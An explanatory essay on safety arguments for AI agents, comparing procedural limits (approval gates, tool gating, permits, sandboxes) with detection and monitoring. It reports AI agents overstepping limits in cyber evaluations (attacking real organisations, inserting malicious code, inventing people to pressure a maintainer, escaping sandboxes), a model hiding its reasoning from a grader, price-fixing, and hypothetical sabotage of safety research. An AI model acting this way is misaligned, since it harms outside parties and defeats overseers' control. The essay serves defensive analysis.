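The check on approved files had no effect on the attacks in the table because it addresses a different problem, tampering after approval. It raised the share of those attempts that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making each approval valid only once raised the share of reused approvals that were blocked from 77.8% to 100%. Both results support the matching steps in the approval procedure for Keller Print's bank details.

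Testing revealed four faults in the software that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. One made certain requests fail every time, so the system looked strict when it was broken. Another made the log lose about 10% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. Jing fixed the log, but an auditor using the earlier version would not have known that entries were missing.

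The study has one author and covers one implementation on one Windows computer. The 11.1% refusal rate is six tasks out of 54, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. Jing did not test collusion between agents, so the results don't show what happens when a planner and its approver share a goal. AuthorityLens would be a useful complement because it searches for routes that need only one party.

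### Telling a model to ask first

Jing also tested the simplest alternative, instructing a model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get past the rules.

These figures make the models look worse than they were because Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the grounds that an agent working alone might approve its own request. A model that followed its instructions perfectly and asked every time would therefore score 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions. The 78.1% is a reasonable estimate of the share of dangerous operations that would go ahead if nobody independent answered the requests, but not of the share that the models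 would carry out without asking.

The models' inconsistency is a better argument against relying on instructions. Jing set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, but a model's five answers to the same case all agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The policy gate always gives the same answer to the same request, whichever model sends it.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

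Jing's gate judges an action after the agent has proposed it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, try to prevent the proposal by hiding dangerous tools. Their method, called causal gating, shows the agent a risky tool only if two conditions hold:

- The tool is on a short path from the current situation to the user's goal.
- A trusted step has already authorised its use, for example by confirming a recipient.

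An agent that only has to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one. To choose a path, the software gives each possible one a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk of the tools

A harmless tool has a risk of 0, a moderately risky one 1 and a dangerous one 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight given to risk. A one-step path that uses a dangerous tool scores 1 + 4λ, and a safe path with six steps scores 6. The software picks the path with the lower score, so it takes the safe path when λ is above 1.25.

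Iyer and Suresh Babu ran 240 attack trials on each of seven models. With their earlier filter, which hides unnecessary tools but ignores risk, 25% of the attacks led the model to use a dangerous tool, compared with none with causal gating. The gated models still completed every task that legitimately needed a dangerous tool, but used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

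The improvement was exactly the same for all seven models, which reflects the design of the test more than the behavior of the models. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and 20 of the 80 offered a dangerous shortcut that the old filter would leave visible to the model. Where possible, they also forced the model to choose one of the visible tools, so it had little chance to resist. This is a fair way to test the filter, but it doesn't show how often real agents would misuse a visible tool.

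The method can go wrong in two ways. With λ set to 0.5, the software failed half the tasks that legitimately needed a dangerous tool, because it selected the shortcut over the longer path and then blocked it as unauthorised. The attacks still failed, so an operator who looked only at security wouldn't notice the mistake. The more serious failure occurred when Iyer and Suresh Babu allowed attackers to forge the authorisation. The attack success rate went back up to 25%, no better than with the old filter.

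### A permit for each action

AgentCap, developed at Virginia Tech (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*), leaves the tools visible but requires a signed permit for each use. The agent submits a request giving the action and its purpose. A policy engine outside the model checks whether the policy allows that purpose, whether the agent has completed the necessary earlier steps, and whether the new permission would be dangerous when combined with those the agent already holds. It also checks where sensitive details came from, as CaMeL does. A separate gateway checks the permit before the tool runs. In the banking tests, a permit to send money lasted 30 seconds and worked once.

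An agent can give another agent no more authority than it has itself. Each refused request lowers the agent's trust score, and under the default settings the agent loses all its permissions at the third suspicious event. This cutoff is a form of detection, though it is based on recorded refusals and requires no guess about the agent's intentions.

InjecAgent, in the table below, is another set of prompt-injection tests.

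| Test | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These losses are much smaller than CaMeL's in the two AgentDojo reruns. One reason is that AgentCap restricts individual actions, so the agent can still change its plan as it learns more. Another is that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies using the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a company rarely has a list of everything its agent will have to do. They did fix the policies before the tests and included no rules about particular attacks. They also compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed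 78% of the harmless tasks and Progent completed 68%.

Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policy, such as a sensitive detail that nobody had marked for checking.

### The cost of refusals and delays

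Checking a rule takes almost no time. Every AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Jing's gate at first took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval in a log of 50,000 entries, but less than 1 millisecond after a rewrite. Asking a language model to judge the same kind of request cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

Designs that change how the agent plans use more tokens. The version of CaMeL that operates a computer used 1.88 times as many as an unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues also tried a similar design that goes back to the planner at every step, and it used about 30 times as many.

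The staff time spent checking refusals can cost far more than the computing. If the limits wrongly refused 11.1% of the payments agent's million actions a year, checking those refusals at ten minutes each would take about eleven full-time jobs. A monitor with the same false-alarm rate would create the same amount of work. But a fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so correcting one rule can remove thousands of refusals. The mismatch between Jing's gate and sandbox is an example.

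### What the tests can't show about a much more capable model

If none of 629 attacks succeeds, the true success rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, provided the attacks are a random sample of those the system will face. Like a monitor's miss rate, this bound is of little use for predicting whether an attacker who searches for a working attack will find one.

In the AgentCap tests, both models seem to have worked under the same policies. If so, the gaps that some attacks on GPT-4o used were still there for GPT-5.4, and the newer model's score of zero must be partly due to its own resistance to injected instructions. A model that was itself trying to find those gaps might do better than the injected instructions did.

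CaMeL has a more basic limitation here, because it depends on the privileged model to write an honest plan. It protects that model from outsiders, but a dishonest model could include a payment to a fraudster in the plan from the start. Only policies on tool use could then block the payment, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies.

Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Dongol uses a proof checker to study agents that follow a plan fixed in advance while a separate model reads untrusted material. An agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing to an outsider beyond what they could learn if a model that ignores injections carried out the same plan. Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, before it first reads untrusted material, the system permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The system then denies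 any request to use those tools, however clever the injection is and whatever data the model puts in the request.

The proof doesn't cover usefulness, so an agent that could do nothing would pass. It also assumes that the planner and the software enforcing the limits are trustworthy, that each injection causes only one action, and that the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on secrets or on how the system responds. A much more capable model might well try something, see what the system refuses, and adjust. Dongol leaves models that behave this way to future work.

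## Which harms can procedure not prevent?

In most tests of procedural limits, the attack needs an action the user never authorised, which a limit can block. A procedural argument can fail in four other situations: an agent does harm using only its intended permissions, the necessary limit is impossible to state or enforce, someone grants wider permissions than they intended, or the enforcement mechanism breaks.

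### Harm within granted permissions

Suppose the payments company also asks its agent to compare printers' quotes and recommend a supplier. A dishonest agent that favours Keller Print would open the same quotes as an honest one and file the same kind of report. An access rule has the form

rule(agent, action, object) = allow or refuse

All three inputs are the same for honest and slanted advice, so the rule has to allow both or block both. The company could add a rule about the report's content, but enforcing it would require a detector of bad advice. Mathematical proofs are an exception because a simple program can check them step by step, no matter who wrote them, but most advice can't be checked this way.

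Anthropic reports that in a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 rationalised engaging in price-fixing, which it had previously described as unethical. An agent that is allowed to set prices and write to other firms needs no further permission to fix prices with them.

An agent could do more damage in safety research. Suppose a developer asks an agent to measure a new monitor's miss rate on 1,000 harmful actions, of which the monitor misses 50. The agent is allowed to remove corrupted records before the analysis. If it removes 30 of the missed cases by falsely labeling them corrupted, the reported miss rate is 20 out of 970, or about 2% instead of 5%, and the developer may then rely on that monitor for years.

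Detection is weak here too, because deliberately bad work looks much like an honest mistake. Suppose two printers are equally good, so an honest agent would recommend each half the time. If a slanted agent recommends Keller Print 55% of the time, the company would need about 780 recommendations for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At ten recommendations a month, that would take six and a half years. A slant half as large would take four times as long to detect. In practice the company wouldn't know that the honest share was 50%, which makes detection harder.

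Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that AISI gave four Claude models safety research tasks with a credible opportunity to undermine the work quietly, and none did so unprompted. This is reassuring about those models if AISI would have recognised subtle sabotage and the models didn't behave well merely because they recognised a test.

Limits still help when the harm is proportional to something the system counts. If the company spends at most €3,000 a month on printing, slanted advice about printers can't waste more than that. The harm from a misleading safety study has no such limit, and an access rule could prevent it only by keeping the agent out of the research altogether.

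### Rules that nobody can enforce by watching one run

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, examined in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which rules a mechanism can enforce by following a program step by step and stopping it when its next step would break the rule. The payment service's cap works this way.

Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad event never happens". If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In symbols, for a property P and a run σ,

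if σ breaks P, then some finite beginning of σ has no continuation that satisfies P

A rule that the agent never pays out more than €20,000 in a day is a safety property, and the payment service can block the payment that would break it. A requirement that the agent eventually pay every genuine invoice is not a safety property, because the agent could still pay an invoice tomorrow, no matter how late it is.

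Adding a 30-day deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, but the mechanism still can't enforce it, since stopping the agent on day 30 doesn't pay the supplier. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed that a mechanism can enforce more kinds of rule if it can also hold back actions or insert its own. For example, the payment service could pay overdue invoices itself, but it would need a reliable way to tell which are genuine.

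Rules about secrets are harder to enforce because checking them requires comparing several possible runs. Suppose the company secretly plans to drop Keller Print, and the agent tips off an outsider by paying Keller last that month. Every payment is legitimate, and the order reveals the secret only if the agent would have chosen a different order without the plan, which can't be determined by monitoring a single run.

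The company can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as paying invoices in the order they arrive. This prevents the signal, but it also stops the agent from paying an urgent invoice early. CaMeL's restrictions on where data may go involve a similar compromise, which is one reason they can block harmless work.

A rule that the agent must do its best has the same problem as a rule about secrets. Whether a piece of research was the agent's best work depends on what it could have produced in another run.

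### Whether a permission can leak

Even a simple access rule protects little if the agent can acquire new permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how hard it is to rule this out. Their model starts with a table of permissions like the one for the payments agent and adds a list of commands that can change it. If certain permissions are present, a command adds or removes permissions, or creates or deletes rows and columns. A typical command lets a file's owner give someone else permission to read it.

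A permission leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell of the table that didn't already contain it. Someone checking for leaks would normally exclude trusted parties, such as the finance manager, who could grant the permission deliberately.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given permission can leak. In their proof, the table's cells store the memory of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer), and the commands carry out its steps. The permission leaks exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts.

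As with the impossibility proofs about detection, this result concerns algorithms that must work for every system. Several kinds of restricted system escape it:

- **Systems that can't create new parties or objects.** These have a finite number of possible tables, so a program can in principle check every table the commands can reach. The payments table has three rows, four columns and four kinds of permission, which gives 2^48, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. If only the finance manager can change permissions, the agent can reach very few of them.
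- **Systems in which each command makes only one change.** An algorithm can always decide these, but they are too restrictive for most uses. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes.
- **Take-grant systems.** Here permissions spread only through a few fixed rules for taking and granting them. Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that a program can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system.

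An AI agent that can start subagents, create files and pass on its permissions has the features that make the general question undecidable. The company can cap the number of subagents and files, which makes the number of possible tables finite. More simply, it can ensure that no command available to any agent can add the permission to change bank details. An engineer can confirm this by reading the list of commands.

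Such an analysis covers only the permissions in the table, which may be broader than the owner intended.

### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI tests how well AI agents can attack simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

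| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, but 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

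In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

No agent escaped from its sandbox, which protected AISI's other systems as intended. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls what happened an authority failure, meaning that the agents could do more than anyone intended to authorise. AISI gave them access to the whole internet so that they could download tools. Limiting them to a list of approved download sites would have come closer to least privilege. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

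AISI had not told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. These two problems are only part of the explanation, since agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

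The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and noticed the actions on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped every run within an hour.

### What the replays found

AISI then tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code, this time with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet. They also added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

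After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well reduced this to three of 25 samples. That is a large improvement for one instruction, and the instruction might have worked better in the user's prompt, where such instructions usually appear. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for the instruction to count as a limit in a procedural argument.

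Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
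| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The right-hand column is useful for judging procedure. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it met or expected obstacles. Obstacles therefore do stop some models that would not hold back on moral grounds, but GPT-5.5's score might rise if the obstacles were weaker or the model were more capable.

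The low rates for newer Claude models are harder to interpret, because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test, but Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Figures like these are not a safe basis for a bound. AISI (2026) rightly concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

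### Internet access that nobody meant to give

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic then checked its own tests. As quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs. Four of those runs affected the same organisation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, bringing the total to seven runs.

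In all four incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environments had left access open. Lee and colleagues' example of a strong deductive argument was that a system with no external network access can't send sensitive data out. Anthropic's tests show that such an argument can fail because its premise is false, even when the reasoning is valid. An ordinary program inside the environment can easily test this premise before each run by trying to reach the internet, and the run can start only if the attempt fails.

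The consequences were more serious than in AISI's test. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

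Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. Even so, it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had kept Claude off the internet as intended.

Anthropic has since made this kind of mistake less likely by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported this change and said that Claude had also submitted real web forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

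### When the enforcement mechanism breaks

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain AI agents during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet. But they could use a shared service for installing software. They exploited flaws in it that nobody had known about, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

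The shared service was part of the enforcement mechanism here because it could reach places that the agents were not supposed to reach, so an engineer would have needed to check it as well as the sandbox.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found ways to share their discoveries. If each of 5,000 runs has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, at least one run will almost certainly succeed (a 99.3% chance). About five agents would get out if the runs stayed separate, but all 5,000 might if the agents could share what they found.

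People at OpenAI had warnings from late May, when a team saw unauthorised communication and internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted its tests without understanding the wider problem. It recognised what was happening only after another alert on 19 July.

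OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI involved different failures, but all lacked monitoring. With better limits, though, Anthropic's and AISI's agents would have had far less opportunity to do harm.

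### Models that are good at finding flaws

An enforcement mechanism with a flaw can still work for years if nobody finds the flaw. Flaws are less likely to stay hidden as models get better at attacking software. In May 2026, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's two simulated attack exercises in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No model had completed the second exercise before.

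A simple calculation shows why this threatens old safety cases. Suppose a mechanism has N lines of code with d exploitable flaws per line on average, scattered independently, and a model can find a share q of them. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − e^(−d × N × q)

With one flaw per 100,000 lines, an invented but convenient figure, the results are:

| Size of the mechanism | Model finds 1% of flaws | Model finds every flaw |
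|---|---|---|
| 250,000 lines | 2.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 lines | 0.01% | 1% |

The larger mechanism looks fairly safe against the weaker model but is almost useless against the stronger one, so a safety case has to specify how capable an attacker the mechanism can withstand.

Developers can use the same skill in defence. OpenAI is investing in using its models to test its isolation measures continuously. This works best if the testing model is at least as capable as the isolated model and reports everything it finds, which a misaligned model might not do.

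### Safeguards that AI wrote

Suppose the payments company asks its agent to improve the payment service's code. The company can no longer claim that the cap holds regardless of the agent's intentions, because those intentions may have affected the cap. Its argument now depends on the agent being trustworthy or on a reviewer noticing any flaw the agent left.

Keeping the agent away from the payment service's code might not be enough. Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it produces, even if their source code is clean. The company would also have to protect the compiler, the software libraries and the system that installs updates, which is a lot to protect if AI writes much of the company's code.

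### Making the mechanism harder to break

One remedy, as the table above suggests, is to make the enforcement mechanism much smaller by moving as much as possible outside it, including convenient shared services. A flaw in the parts moved out then can't break the limit. People may also be able to write and review a small mechanism without the model's help.

Engineers can sometimes go further and prove that a small mechanism works. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the work took about 20 person-years. The Unfireable Safety Kernel has proofs for a much smaller part of its behaviour.

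Formal proof also offers a way to use AI-written code safely. A proof checker can verify each step, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote the program or the proof. They still have to trust the checker and the hardware, and make sure that the specification matches what they want. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory without permission. A proof that assumes the processor works correctly can't rule out such a flaw.

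Physical separation removes the need to trust some of the software. A computer with no network connection can't send data over a network, however many flaws its software has. But a model is useful only if its work leaves the computer, and that transfer becomes the weak point. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is thought to have reached computers with no internet connection on USB drives. Even complete separation doesn't prevent the model from giving bad advice.

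OpenAI has built a less drastic form of separation. Its network controls are meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or its other internal networks. Like dual authorization, this helps much less if the two barriers share a flaw.

People who don't depend on the model can be a further barrier. In AISI's test, the maintainer could read the proposed code directly and had the authority to refuse it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Such people are also much less independent if they ask the same model whether its code is safe.

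Independent people can still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

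## How can one safety argument use both detection and procedure?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule combines detection and procedure. Someone or something has to raise an alarm, and the rule then limits how long the activity can continue while staff investigate. Security engineers and AI researchers disagree about which of the two a safety argument should rely on more.

### Locks, alarms and inspectors

Lampson (2004) argued in *Computer security in the real world* that everyday security depends more on punishment than on locks. Breaking into a house or stealing from a shop is easy, but thieves get caught often enough to make crime an unattractive career. Locks mainly keep out casual intruders. Safe-deposit boxes protect valuables much better, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them only for things they seldom need. Lampson therefore thought that detecting attacks, recovering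 from them and punishing the attackers mattered more than preventing attacks.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, applied this view to AI in the 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. If a model refuses to help someone build a biological weapon, that person will look for help elsewhere. Many questions are ambiguous. Perhaps 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons and 10% do not. Someone trying to get past refusals needs only one successful attempt, while avoiding detection requires every request to go unnoticed. A developer can also flag many more requests than it refuses, because a flag takes investigators' time but doesn't get in the user's way. Barak accepts that this kind of monitoring conflicts with privacy.

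A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the request as harmful. Barak is therefore comparing two detectors, one that blocks a request immediately and one that alerts investigators. The comparison leaves out limits that work without detecting harm, such as a spending cap.

A commenter on the essay agreed that detection matters more, but for a different reason. They thought customer misuse was a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI, and that catching a scheming model in the act would be valuable evidence that might change what people and organisations do. Barak replied that the point applied beyond misuse, and that some detection would always be necessary if even a small fraction of AI systems were misaligned.

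*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* takes the opposite side. It starts from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's 1950 advice to Japanese executives to stop depending on inspection for quality, because inspectors find defects only after the factory has made them. The essay compares safety tests and output filters for AI to inspectors at the end of a production line, who can't keep up as production grows. It promotes a product that would still be a detector but would act earlier, by watching a model's internal state and correcting it when it drifts.

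Deming wanted manufacturers to improve the process that made the product, which for AI would mean better training. A spending cap also leaves the model unchanged and only limits how much money a bad one can spend. A commenter on the essay replied that mature industries combine sound design with monitoring and oversight, and that AI will need all three.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, also favour combining detection and procedure. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would keep testing models before release, but rely more on releasing them in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents well and requiring developers to renew a model's authorisation.

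### What deterrence requires

Lampson's argument depends on the attacker making a calculation. A theft is unattractive if

gain < chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose a clerk could steal €20,000 with a 30% chance of getting caught, and would value the loss of job, reputation and freedom at €300,000. The expected punishment is €90,000, so a sensible clerk won't steal, and deterrence can prevent most theft even with a detector that misses 70% of thefts.

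For this to work, the clerk has to know about the risk, have something to lose, and respond to the risk by staying honest. An AI agent may not meet any of these conditions. An agent that misreads an invoice or follows a prompt injection isn't weighing the consequences. A scheming agent might weigh them, but nobody knows what it would count as a loss. Shutting down one copy may not matter to it if thousands of others keep running. Retraining might matter more, but nobody can quantify that loss as the clerk could quantify their own.

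The agent may also respond to the risk by hiding what it does. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned about how to stop a grader from noticing its actions, but left this out of its written reasoning. People who commit fraud also hide what they do, but most people never commit fraud, partly because they could go to prison.

Deterrence still works on some of the people around the agent, such as a dishonest employee. It works less well on a stranger who sends forged invoices, because attackers on a network are hard even to find, as Lampson acknowledged. He also made an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker. An agent with unknown aims is closer to that kind of attacker than to a burglar. For such an agent, detection has to stop the harm or let someone repair it, and a detector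 that misses 70% of thefts is no longer good enough.

### What fraud examiners find

Companies have long had to deal with theft by trusted insiders. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

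Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. More than half the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring first detected only about 3% of the frauds, though it found them after a median of seven months.

Keller Print will phone if its money doesn't arrive, so the payments company has a way to detect missing payments that it didn't have to build. The company would lose some of this protection if AI agents replaced the clerks who might notice something odd, or if Keller Print used an agent that didn't chase late payments.

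Companies with certain controls had much smaller losses. The median loss was $70,000 at companies that proactively monitored their data and $150,000 at those that did not. For surprise audits, the figures were $74,000 and $149,000. But companies with these controls may also be better run in other ways, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. ACFE doesn't include separation of duties among the 18 controls it compares.

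The survey can't settle the dispute between limits and detection, because it includes only frauds that someone discovered and so leaves out any that a good limit prevented. It does suggest that missing or weak limits matter, since examiners blamed a lack of internal controls for about a third of the cases and the overriding of existing controls for another 19%.

The figures on collusion are the most useful for designing limits.

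| Number of fraudsters | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups stole faster than individuals, but their frauds didn't last longer. Dual authorization is weak against collusion, but a cap on how fast money can leave still works when everyone who approves a payment is dishonest.

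### Limiting both the speed and the time

A cap limits how fast an agent can lose money, and detection limits how long the losses continue:

loss ≤ cap per day × days until someone stops the agent

Suppose the payments company has a cap of €20,000 a day and a weekly reconciliation, in which an accountant compares the payments with the company's own orders. If the first reconciliation catches the problem, the company loses at most €140,000. The cap alone would allow a loss of about €7.3 million a year, and with only the reconciliation, the agent might be able to empty the account within a week.

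Both safeguards can fail. Suppose each reconciliation has a 10% chance of missing the problem, and the cap has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year. The account holds €50 million, and the company loses all of it if the cap fails. The table shows the expected loss for a year in which the agent starts stealing on the first day and takes as much as the cap allows.

| Part of the expected loss | Each check misses independently | 10% of thefts escape every check |
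|---|---|---|
| Before the first check | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Extra, because checks miss | €16,000 | €714,000 |
| Failure of the cap | €50,000 | €50,000 |

If the misses are independent, most of the expected loss comes from the first week, and the company can reduce that part with a lower cap or more frequent checks. Failure of the cap adds about three times as much expected loss as missed checks do, and it is by far the worst outcome. If the agent were likely to start stealing only once in ten years, the expected losses from the first week and from missed checks would fall to a tenth of what they are now, and failure of the cap would account for most of the total.

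The right-hand column covers the case where a forgery that gets past the accountant's reconciliation in the first week will probably work again in the second. Missed forgeries then cost more than everything else combined, even though the miss rate for any one check is still 10%.

Each of these problems has a fairly cheap remedy. Adding a different kind of check every quarter, such as asking suppliers what they have received, would reduce the €714,000 to €168,000 if it caught whatever the weekly check missed. Limiting the payment service to a separate account holding €60,000 would reduce the expected loss from a failed cap from €50,000 a year to €60.

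### Layers of protection

Chemical engineers have a standard method for adding up safeguards of different kinds, called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply this by the chance that each safeguard fails:

accidents per year = initial problems per year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Suppose the payments company receives ten forged requests a year to change bank details. The clerk, the bank's check of the account name, and the weekly reconciliation each miss 10% of them. A theft should then go unnoticed through the first reconciliation about once in 100 years. If the company will accept this only once in 1,000 years, it needs another layer that fails at most 10% of the time. That layer could be a limit or a detector, because the method treats both as layers that might fail when needed.

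The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out strict rules for independence. For example, an analyst can count a work team only once per scenario, so two operators on the same shift don't make two layers. If the layers share a cause of failure, engineers need a different method that models the shared cause.

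Each layer's failure rate also includes anything that could stop the layer from working. Pressure relief valves, which prevent tanks from bursting, typically failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time when needed. But workers had left a shut-off valve next to them closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. Industry guidance therefore assumes a 10% failure rate for this arrangement until a site proves that its rate is lower. A setting similarly left Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off for eleven months.

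Bridges and colleagues also give no credit to a layer unless it is maintained well enough to achieve its claimed failure rate. Most of the companies they deal with test their equipment, but not whether staff respond properly to alarms. Bridges and colleagues complain that some analysts adjust the numbers until the risk looks acceptable.

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) supports these worries. It examined seven studies of British fuel tanks after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. Most of the studies used some unsuitable or very uncertain data, and some handled dependencies inconsistently. Human error dominated many of the estimates, yet only one study tested how changing an input would affect its answer.

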